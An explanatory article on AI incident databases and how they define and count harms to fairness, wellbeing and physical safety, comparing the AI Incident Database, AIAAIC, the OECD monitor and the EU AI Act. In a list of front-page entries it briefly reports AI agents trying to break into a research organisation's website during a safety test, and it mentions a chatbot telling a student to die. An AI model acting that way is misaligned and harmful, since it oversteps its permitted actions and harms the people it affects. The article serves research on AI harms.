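# Counting harms to fairness and wellbeing in AI incident records

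## What an AI incident record is

An AI incident record is an organised archive of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Non-profit groups, researchers and one intergovernmental organisation compile the best-known records, mostly from news coverage, so that people who build, buy or regulate AI systems can look up what has gone wrong before. They have to decide what counts as harm, which can include death and physical injury, but also false accusations, humiliation and worse service than other people receive.

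Partnership on AI's announcement *When AI Systems Fail* introduced the AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020. It gave three examples of AI failure: a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash" in the markets in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person in 2019. A road-safety agency would want a record of the pedestrian's death but have little use for the other two. A financial regulator would want the crash and a civil rights lawyer would want the arrest, so it is not obvious that all three belong in one archive.

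### Two older archives

The database's designer, the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, borrowed from two existing archives, and neither had ever had to settle that question.

One model for AI incident records was the record of accidents and incidents in commercial aviation. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns crew members first. Investigators' findings go into a searchable archive with the location, weather, aircraft and phase of flight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, holds incident records back to 1978. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) gives this practice much of the credit for the safety of flying, and notes that deaths per passenger mile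 have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Better safety systems and training also contributed to that fall, so the archive's own effect is hard to measure.

The other was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known security flaws in software, with 141,076 entries in 2020. CVE chiefly gives each flaw a single identifier, so that people who study, score or repair the flaw can all refer to it the same way. Other people build separate schemes on top of these identifiers to judge how serious the flaws are.

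The AI Incident Database combined aviation's searchable narratives with CVE's numbering. It calls both a pedestrian's death and a narrow escape "incidents", whereas aviation separates accidents from incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) went through the alternatives to "incident" that the founders had rejected. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific.

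Incidents are also easier to define in aviation than in AI, because aircraft all operate in much the same setting and investigators can agree on what damage looks like. AI systems operate in settings as varied as hiring, policing, medicine and children's television. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* cites the lack of clear boundaries around algorithms, intelligence and harm as the reason for an adaptive approach. Editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as cases arrive.

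### From private lists to a public database

Before 2020, individuals recorded AI failures in lists they kept on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor names three of these people: Catherine Olsson, who worked in technology, Patrick Hall, in legal practice, and Charlie Pownall, in reputation management. Someone looking for past problems with machine translation, for example, had to go through the links one by one, and each list reflected its owner's view of what mattered. Several list-keepers gave their collections to the new database, which opened with more than 1,000 documents covering fewer than 100 incidents.

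The AI Incident Database had a wide scope from the start. The Partnership on AI announced it as a collection of cases in which AI had caused "safety, fairness, or other real-world problems", reasoning that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong. The database describes its first thousand reports as "intentionally broad in nature". Incident 1 is YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos to children, and incident 3 is the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8.

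The Partnership's membership shaped the database's design. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and its board is split between corporate members and civil society groups, who often disagree. In 2018 one of its working groups briefly considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image classifiers, but could not because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor therefore kept official interpretation out of the database and let outside groups add their own taxonomies, which are sets of labels for filtering and counting incidents. A mock-up in the 2020 paper shows a "Fairness" set, which an advocacy group might maintain, next to an "Industry" set from a business consultancy. The plan included harm to fairness from the beginning, as one of several ways to view the data.

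The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and by mid-November the numbering had reached 1828. The highest number is not an exact count of incidents, because editors retire duplicates.

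### The basic terms

The database's current definitions come from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*.

- An AI incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, a case that appears in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of the three large public records. The word "alleged" is there because editors log what public sources assert and do not rule on whether it is true.
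- A report is a source document about an incident. In 2020 the Boeing entry had 18 of them. A later article or lawsuit about the same event normally becomes another report under the same number, so a count of reports measures publicity as much as harm.
- An AI system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without it. In incident 72 a translation system turned a social media user's "good morning" into "attack them", which resulted in the user's arrest. The system did not carry out the arrest, and calling it implicated does not put the whole blame on it or on its maker.
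- A near harm is an event that would have caused harm had something outside the system not prevented it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The rescue has to come from outside: if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not.
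- An issue, or hazard, is a known way in which harm could occur, with no harmful event yet identified. Small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier, for example, and that stays an issue until somebody exploits it and harm or near harm follows.
- A variant is a further event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as an incident already on file. If a translation service has produced a sexist translation for one user and then does the same to another, the second case is a variant.

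Issues and variants came later than the rest. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced issues to clear a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no event. They added variants because they expected generative AI to cause an almost vertical rise in the number of incidents. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, calls an issue a "hazard". In 2024, Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the standard term and planned to adopt it in the database, but the October 2026 guide still has "issue" as its formal term.

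### Fairness, wellbeing and physical injury

A physical safety incident causes or nearly causes death, bodily injury or physical damage. The warehouse robot incident is a clear example because it happened on a known day in a known building, and a hospital could count the injured.

Harm to fairness is worse treatment or worse results for people because of the group they belong to. It includes wrongful decisions that fall mainly on one group. One incident in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues concerns speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Researchers ran recordings from five US cities through all five systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system makes mistakes, so a single speaker with a bad transcript could not detect this disparity without a comparison between the groups.

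Harm to wellbeing is damage to a person's mental health, dignity, autonomy or ability to live their life, and it does not require bodily injury. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In incident 36, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because a recognition system had picked up her picture on the side of a bus. Anyone can read the chatbot's message or see the false match, but judging how badly the person was hurt depends on their own account and partly on what the people around them regard as an injury.

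Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built a taxonomy for the database based on the difference between tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage, which includes money lost to fraud as well as physical injury. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and depends partly on social norms. One event can cause several kinds of harm. A wrongful arrest takes away a person's freedom and may damage their standing and peace of mind. If it resulted from a system whose false matches fall mainly on one group, it is also part of a harm to fairness.

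### Two other public records

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) is slightly older than the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open, public-interest resource independent of government and industry. Members of the public can submit cases, and its editors select entries by hand. AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces AIAAIC's own definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The most recent separate count of its entries, in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), is 1,478.

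The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to sort incidents. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups that mention AI. A small language model filters out what looks irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in each group, and the group receives the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary and assigns a type of harm, such as psychological harm, violation of rights, injury or death.

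In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as either hand-edited record. Much of the gap comes from how the monitor counts. Its entries for 5 December include, as a hazard, a speech in which the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service warned of catastrophic AI risks. News that appears more than four days after an event is also likely to become a separate entry, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach it to the existing one. The monitor's labels do not always fit the OECD's definitions. Another entry from the same day concerns an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom a scammer had targeted with AI-generated photographs. The monitor classed the case as an incident, which by definition requires actual harm, although bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money.

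To bring the three archives to a comparable size, Allmendinger and colleagues removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, merged duplicates, and kept only events recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. This left 6,129 incidents found only in the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined. Neither figure measures how often AI does harm, because all three archives depend heavily on what becomes public. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

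### The question of scope

The rule that decides which events enter a record is its scope. A broad record admits harms of any kind. A narrow record admits only one kind, such as physical injury. All three of these archives are broad, and the mixture is easy to see on the front page of the AI Incident Database, which in mid-November 2026 displayed five entries:

- AI agents tried to break into a research organisation's website during a safety test.
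- An altered video had a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a fake remedy for parasites.
- A hospital's researchers reportedly put patient data into AI tools without permission.
- A Taiwanese fraud ring allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people.
- A self-driving bus in Japan hit a stone wall during a passenger trial and injured nobody.

A record of physical safety incidents would include the bus incident. The question of scope is whether the other four belong in the same record or in separate archives.

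## The argument for counting every kind of harm, and the objections

Five arguments support keeping the stone wall and the fake parasite remedy in one archive. They are independent, so a reader can reject one and accept the rest, and some are much stronger than others.

### AI has no single setting

McGregor designed the AI Incident Database to show people what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system. People who search it for this do not yet know what kind of harm to look for, so a database limited to bodily injury would leave out other harms they need to find. That limit would matter little in aviation, where everyone knows roughly what a bad outcome looks like, but people can deploy AI systems anywhere. McGregor imagines a product manager who is planning a video recommender for children. The manager's search turns up the YouTube Kids case, which an injury-only archive would not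 contain, and the manager can then write requirements for moderation and marketing before launch.

The argument works only for an archive with this purpose. A road-safety agency, for example, wants to know how many people automated cars have hurt, and a narrow record is enough for that.

It also leaves open where to stop, since almost anything can "go wrong". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, mentions a similar puzzle about whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A broad record needs some limit, and in the AI Incident Database it comes from the other parts of the definition, such as the requirement that an event has occurred, not just a risk of one.

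Another practical reason to count every kind of harm is that other people already watch for physical injuries. An early tally in the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* put physical health and safety at 24% of incidents. The post argued that society's existing checks, such as lab tests and independent certification, were ready for only that quarter. This is a little unfair to courts and equality regulators, which do deal with discrimination, though usually only after somebody complains. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, argues that structural disadvantage may come to light only if the person affected points it out. Such disadvantage is harder to notice than a crash, because a rejected job applicant, for example, normally cannot see how the same software treated the other applicants.

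### One fault can cause different harms

Suppose a police force uses software to compare a suspect's photograph with a gallery of a million faces, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. One search will return about ten wrong matches. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every match is wrong, and an innocent person goes to jail if an officer treats the best match as an identification.

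Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and its software misreads one picture in 100,000. On average, it will misread one about every three hours of driving. If the car acts on that picture alone, it may mistake a face in an advertisement for a pedestrian and brake hard, and the lorry behind may run into it.

Both designs have the same fault. Even a very low error rate produces regular errors at high volume, and nobody checks the output before it leads to action. The result may be an arrest or a collision, depending on the setting. If injuries and rights violations were recorded in separate archives, an engineer who read only one would not see that the same fault can cause both.

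McGregor uses a real case in the same way. In incident 36, a woman was falsely accused of jaywalking because of her picture on a bus. She was publicly shamed but not physically injured. McGregor still recommends her case to engineers of self-driving cars, because pictures of people can also confuse the cars' image recognition and should be included in safety tests.

The argument is weaker when one looks at the faults in detail. A stricter threshold for face matches would help the police but not the car. The two systems have different software and training data, so the advice that applies to both is to get a second source of evidence before doing something that is hard to undo. Some engineers will find that too general to justify reading through a thousand incidents. Keeping the cases together also helps people find common causes only if somebody has worked out what the causes were, and news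 reports tend to include little about technical causes. For this reason, one of the database's taxonomies, Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks each cause as "known" or "potential".

The argument is stronger for language models. In *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper on what the field should cover, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both come from properties of the text it learned from. Here the two harms share a model as well as a general type of fault, and a developer can reduce both by filtering the training data. If a company puts one model into a school, a clinic and a bank, a single flaw could cause three kinds of harm.

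Two narrow archives could avoid the problem by sharing a set of labels for causes, much as separate groups of security researchers share CVE numbers. But their maintainers would have to agree on the labels and link their entries, and the two archives would then work more or less as one broad archive.

### Kind of harm is a poor guide to severity

Every kind of harm ranges from trivial to ruinous, which weakens the argument for recording only injuries because they seem more serious than other harms. A delivery robot that bruises someone's shin has caused a minor physical injury. A wrongful accusation of fraud can cost a family its savings without physically injuring anyone, and in the Dutch childcare benefits case many families also lost children to foster care.

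Safety engineers already judge the severity of a harm separately from its kind, and some have begun to do so for unfairness. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted preliminary hazard analysis, a standard engineering method in which analysts list what could go wrong with a system before anyone has designed it in detail, then estimate how bad and how likely each problem would be. The fairness version has five levels of impact. "None" is for a difference in treatment that is intentional and justified. "Low" means minor unfairness to a few people, "moderate" means that some people or groups lose out in one or more decisions, and "high" means a substantial effect on their treatment or opportunities. "Critical" is for structural unfairness that may break the law or an organisation's own policies.

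An editor could use this scale to distinguish a biased photo crop from a biased benefits system, but not to compare either with a broken leg, because nobody has established how severe "high" unfairness is relative to a serious injury.

Comparing injuries with each other also involves a value judgment. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. On one of the scales Starr described, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. Another scale could treat the two as equal, and no measurement would show which scale was right.

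Physical injury does have the advantage of being an easy test to apply. An editor can usually tell from a news story whether somebody went to hospital. Judging how badly an accusation damaged someone's life takes longer and leaves more room for error, so a small team might reasonably use the cruder test even though it would miss some serious cases.

### A broad record can be filtered

If an archive records only physical injuries, anyone who wants to study other harms has to collect reports of them later, perhaps years later, from news pages that may have disappeared. With a broader archive, people who want only the physical injuries can filter out the rest. If nobody knows what questions people will ask of an archive in ten years, it is safer to collect too much. This is probably the best of the five arguments, because people can accept it without agreeing on which harms matter most.

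The argument depends on two conditions, and the first is reliable labels. If labellers overlook one physical injury in five, anyone who filters for injuries misses a fifth of them and may never find out. A team that collected only injuries might have missed fewer. People also disagree about how to label harms to fairness and wellbeing, so filters for those harms are even less reliable.

The second condition is that editors have enough time, and the AI Incident Database has fallen well short of meeting it. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 214 of its more than 750 incidents had labels from the Georgetown harm taxonomy and 188 had labels from the taxonomy of technical failures. Filtering by kind of harm therefore covered less than 30% of the archive. The Georgetown labels were only meant to illustrate what labelling could do, but a user who wanted to find every physical injury would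 still have had to read the other 500 or so incidents.

The OECD avoids the shortage of time by using software to label entries, so it can label every one. But a systematic mistake by the software affects every filtered count.

### Developers cannot plead ignorance

McGregor's last argument is that sharing a list of bad outcomes takes away an excuse. Technology companies are famous for moving quickly without considering everything that could go wrong, but once they have such a list, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". Every entry has its own link, which an employee with doubts about a product can send to a manager.

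"Impossible" is too strong, since a company can easily fail to read an archive. But it can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a problem already on file, such as the passport photo checker that told Asian people their eyes were closed. The AI Incident Database's post went further, promising to ensure that such "failures of imagination" could happen only once, but the database has since had to create a category, called variants, for incidents that repeat earlier ones.

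The argument supports counting every kind of harm because people are less likely to know about the less obvious ones. Everyone who builds a self-driving car already knows that cars can kill people, but someone who builds a translation feature may well never have considered that a mistranslated greeting could get a user arrested. How much companies will cooperate with an archive that also exposes them to blame is a separate question.

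### Trivial entries can bury grave ones

An archive that accepts every kind of harm will accept a lot of small ones. They fill up search results, and an editor who spends an afternoon writing up an offensive photo caption has less time for documenting a death.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this worry. They want "AI safety" to cover all harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, and some people fear that research on catastrophes would suffer. Their reply is that this research would lose only its automatic priority. Funders would judge every project by how much harm it could prevent, and if preventing catastrophes came out on top, it would still get the most support. (They suspect that it would not.)

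This answer is reasonable for research funding, where somebody ranks the proposals, but it works less well for archives, which mostly do not rank their entries. A death and an offensive caption each count as one entry in a total, so the answer applies to archives only if editors record the severity of each harm as well as its kind.

A narrow scope would not keep out small entries either. An archive of physical safety incidents would still include the Japanese bus that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. A minimum level of severity would remove small entries of every kind, including some of the most useful ones. Aviation keeps records of small cockpit fires that the crew put out, because the next one might spread.

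Repeated harms are easier to deal with. Paeth and colleagues note that a popular chatbot with a small chance of error can still affect thousands of people. If an archive gave each of them a separate number, these cases would soon make up most of its records. Archives can avoid this by grouping the cases as variants of one incident. Paeth and colleagues also see a role for specialist archives such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, whose maintainers know one type of incident well.

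### People disagree about fairness and wellbeing

Almost everyone accepts that a broken leg is a harm, but people agree much less about when unequal results are unfair or whether humiliation by a machine is an injury. An editor who includes such cases therefore seems to be taking sides. Broccia and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that treating people differently is not always unfair and that its fairness depends on the context, the purpose, the law and the effects on the people involved. For example, hardly anyone objects when a hospital hires only licensed nurses, even though this treats unlicensed applicants worse.

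The usual reply is that leaving these cases out also takes sides, because readers will assume that an archive of what goes wrong with AI is complete. Physical safety also involves values. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and argues that whether a risk is acceptable, and to whom, is a social question rather than a technical one. Habli wants the people who bear the risk to have a say in the answer.

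Recording any kind of harm does involve values, but those values are more disputed for some kinds than for others. People will argue less about an archive of broken legs than about an archive of unfair decisions.

McGregor addressed such disputes by using separate taxonomies. The core of the database holds the reports and facts few people would dispute, such as the source, author, date and incident number. Each label carries the name of its taxonomy. If an advocacy group calls an incident discrimination, readers can see whose label that is, and an industry group can label the same incident differently. McGregor expected the taxonomies to "compete for mindshare". At first the incidents did not have titles, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on the wording.

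This does let people who disagree use the same material. A campaigner who wants to ban facial recognition and an engineer who wants to improve it can both work from the entry on a wrongful arrest. But an editor still has to accept that an event involved an alleged harm before it gets a number. A group that sees no harm in the event can withhold its own label, but the entry still counts toward the total.

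There has also been little competition among taxonomies, since labelling takes time and money. By 2024 the two most prominent came from the Georgetown centre and from McGregor and a colleague, not from the rival advocates and consultants in the original mock-up. The incidents now have titles too, some of them qualified with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

### Many of these harms involve no malfunction

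Engineers learn by finding out what broke, but many harms to fairness and wellbeing happen without anything breaking. Software that makes a convincing fake video of a politician, for example, is working as its user intended. Paeth and colleagues had this problem with their own database. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy sorts incidents by technical cause, and it has no good place for deepfakes or for harms to society that do not result from a technical failure. The team advised against applying it to those incidents.

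The best reply comes from safety engineering itself. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes a system's requirements, which describe what it should do, from its safety, which means preventing harm to everything around it. A car driving at exactly the speed limit meets its requirement but is dangerous if a child is in the road. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have neglected safety by equating it with whether the system does what they intended, when what they intended can itself cause harm.

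Khlaaf's definition of safety mentions human lives, the natural environment and monetary assets, but not fairness. Khlaaf also proposes a wider risk assessment, in which analysts should consider protected characteristics such as race, age and disability throughout a system's life, because Khlaaf argues that most of the harms found so far fall disproportionately on protected groups.

Other engineers have applied methods for preventing accidents to social harms. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, uses System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first ask the people with a stake in a system which losses they would find unacceptable. They then look for hazard states, in which a loss has not happened but could, and work out which constraints would keep the system out of them. The unacceptable losses can include fairness or reputation as well as assets,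 and the analysis does not have to begin with a broken part.

Broccia and colleagues tried their fairness method on recruitment at two organisations, an industrial machinery manufacturer and a public higher education institution. They mapped each hiring process from interviews with staff, then examined its steps, decisions and participants to find where unfairness could enter and how it might spread. They found hazards in up to 27% of a process's elements. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the suggested remedies were appropriate, though they expected some to be hard to introduce. The remedies that seemed most transferable were independent review and collective decision-making, neither of which requires code changes. The evidence is staff opinion, and it is not yet known whether hiring became fairer at either organisation.

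So people can learn plenty from a harm that involved no malfunction, but they may be personnel managers rather than programmers. The objection is most convincing for deliberate misuse, which Habli would class as a security event rather than a safety incident. When a fraud ring uses voice-changing software, the software's makers may find no defect to fix, and the entry is more useful to a bank that wants to know what threats its customers face.

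### "Safety" could lose its meaning

Engineers set numerical targets for safety. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale of four integrity levels, and a safety function at the highest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for humiliation. In an earlier paper, Khlaaf warns that people who borrow the terms of safety engineering without its rigour can give others false assurance.

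Khlaaf and Myers West call this borrowing "safety revisionism" and insist that safety must centre on protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets. They object to AI companies replacing established safety assessments with tests of "alignment" or "capabilities", especially for military systems. This is not an argument for a narrow record, because recording discrimination cases does not replace any safety assessment.

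Habli comes closer to criticising broad scope directly. System safety has traditionally dealt with physical damage, first to people and then to property, and has more recently taken in psychological health and the environment. Habli notes that some discussions of AI safety favour an "expansive" scope that extends to discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli still thinks these harms matter, whether or not they count as "safety", and that engineers should consider them systematically, partly because a safety measure can itself restrict people's freedom or make inequality worse.

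*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper's version considers safety alongside privacy, equity and other principles without merging them, so that the people affected can see the trade-offs. An archive can likewise record every kind of harm and label each kind separately.

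Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They deny that this definition makes the term empty, because it still excludes, for example, questions about who may legitimately hold power and work on how AI could help people flourish.

An archive can avoid this argument by not using the word "safety." The AI Incident Database, for example, calls its entries incidents and defines them by harm. Its total confuses people who picture crashes and injuries when someone quotes it as the number of "AI safety incidents." Publishing a separate count for each kind of harm would prevent most of the confusion.

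### Recording concern as well as harm

Some researchers think even harm is too strict a test. In *Troublesome Encounters with Algorithms that go Beyond Computational Processes*, Meunier, Gray and Ricci coined the term "algorithm trouble" for everyday encounters with algorithms that go wrong or unsettle people. They searched Twitter, Instagram and Facebook for posts with hashtags about AI and algorithm failures. One shop had offered a customer plant-based flushable wipes as a substitute for plant-based cheese, which was out of stock. A recommendation system had suggested the National Rifle Association to someone involved in suicide awareness. A home security camera kept detecting faces in the snow, and its owner had to go out and stamp on them.

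Meunier and colleagues think such moments are worth collecting before anyone has decided whether the problem is technical or social. A strange result might need a small repair, or it might be the first sign of something wrong with the whole service, and people often cannot tell which until they have investigated it together.

Their main example is Twitter's image-cropping software, which *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) examines in more detail. In September 2020 a user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, so the software could keep only one of them in the crop. It kept McConnell both times. Other users repeated the test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*, and the accusation of racial bias spread around the world. Twitter dropped the software and said it had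 been wrong to let any algorithm make that choice. It later held an open competition to find biases in the software, and the entries pointed to harms to other groups, including veterans and people with disabilities.

A definition based on harm works poorly for the first post. Two crops of politicians' faces did little damage to anyone, and two pictures are far too few to establish a bias. But the post led to more tests and to the end of the system, and an editor who waited for proof of harm would have missed how that process began.

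The weakness of this approach is that cases that spread easily attract the most concern. Shaffer Shane argues that people make incidents rather than simply finding them, and that this one succeeded because anyone could copy the test and the result made sense in a screenshot. A refused benefit claim or an unsuccessful job application has neither advantage. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that their examples give a very partial picture because they come from global platforms and English-language keywords. An archive of concern would therefore favour visible failures on popular services over cases where an algorithm treated someone badly in private.

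AIAAIC, which records controversies as well as incidents, is the closest to a working example. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. AIAAIC counts the two separately, so anyone interested only in events can leave out the issues.

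## How official definitions draw the line

Governments have had to write lists of harms because a company with a legal duty to report incidents needs to know in advance which ones count. Editors of a private archive can instead accept a doubtful case and adjust their rules afterwards. The official lists differ a great deal. The OECD's covers nearly any harm an AI system could do to anyone, while California's mostly covers deaths and catastrophes.

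### The OECD's list

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions after more than a year of discussion with member governments and outside experts. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health
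- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to the same kinds of harm. Near misses are hazards under this scheme, whereas the AI Incident Database counts a near harm as an incident. The two organisations would therefore differ on how to classify the Uber cars that ran red lights, even if they agreed on the facts.

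The explanatory notes extend the four headings well beyond the mostly physical harms they seem to describe. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation come under the rights heading, while financial losses and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property. Election interference counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as a critical function, and as harm to communities elsewhere.

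These notes cover most of the harms to fairness and wellbeing in the existing archives. The woman shamed for jaywalking suffered damage to her reputation. A student upset by a chatbot's message may have suffered psychological harm. The speech recognition systems that made more mistakes with Black speakers are harder to classify, because unequal error rates do not necessarily break any law. Perset and Aranda treat people who share a characteristic as a community, so an editor could call this harm to a community, but Perset and Aranda do not say how bad a service has to be before it counts as harm.

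The rights heading depends heavily on law, which lets an editor rely on existing rules about what people are owed instead of a personal theory of fairness. But laws differ between countries, so the same hiring software could cause an incident in one and not in another. News reports also tend to appear long before a court has ruled, and until then an editor can only guess whether there was a breach.

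The paper's annex draws on an OECD review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Their definitions of actual harm generally centred on physical injury or on damage to health, property or the environment, so the OECD's own definition is wider than most of those it reviewed. The annex lists seven types of harm: physical, environmental, economic, reputational and psychological harm, harm to the public interest, and harm to human and fundamental rights. An archive could record eleven dimensions of harm, including type, severity, geographic scale, reversibility and tangibility.

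A separate definition covers serious AI incidents, which involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means. They add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which matters for harms to fairness because these are often small losses spread over many people. The most severe category is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

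The OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report anything. The OECD wanted governments to use the same terms but decide for themselves which events to act on.

### Europe's "serious incident"

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does create reporting duties. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The OECD based its own definition of a serious incident on a late draft of this article, so the two definitions are easy to compare.

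| Kind of harm | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, if serious | Any breach of duties under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights |
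| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | The same, if serious | Serious harm to property or the environment |

On paper, the EU's AI Act sets a lower bar for harms to fairness than for physical injuries. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm to health, property or the environment only if that harm is serious, but the clause on fundamental rights has no such condition. Read literally, the clause covers every breach of a duty to protect those rights, however small. Software that unlawfully turned down one job applicant because of her sex would therefore have caused a serious incident, but a robot that bruised someone's shin would not.

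The European Commission, the EU's executive, has tried to raise the threshold for reporting rights infringements. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the rights clause lacks the word "serious" but argues for a narrow reading because the duty as a whole concerns serious incidents. It adds that, without a filter, authorities would receive reports that called for no action. Under this reading, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.

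The draft gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. All three are patterns rather than single events, so one false match that put an innocent person in jail might not qualify, although one death or hospital stay would.

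"Large scale" is also vague. The Commission offers a rough minimum for property, where damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but no such figure for rights. The same draft illustrates indirect causation with the example of a person refused a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable, but it is hard to see how one refused loan could meet the test of scale.

Companies also have to notice a pattern before they can report it. A provider that never compares its system's results for men and women may believe it has nothing to report.

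### Illness, distress and things that work as intended

The draft guidance counts psychological harm only when it amounts to illness. Serious harm to health can include a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. The Commission adapted its list of health harms from EU guidance on medical devices, which may explain the clinical language. Depression that stopped someone from working would qualify, but humiliation or a few weeks of distress would not. The OECD's wider definition of an incident could include both of these lesser harms. A loss of dignity or autonomy without illness would have to qualify under the rights clause, where the test of scale applies again.

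The word "incident" sets another limit, but the Act never defines it. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. It also limits the duty to harm that arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The OECD counts harm from any use of an AI system, including deliberate misuse.

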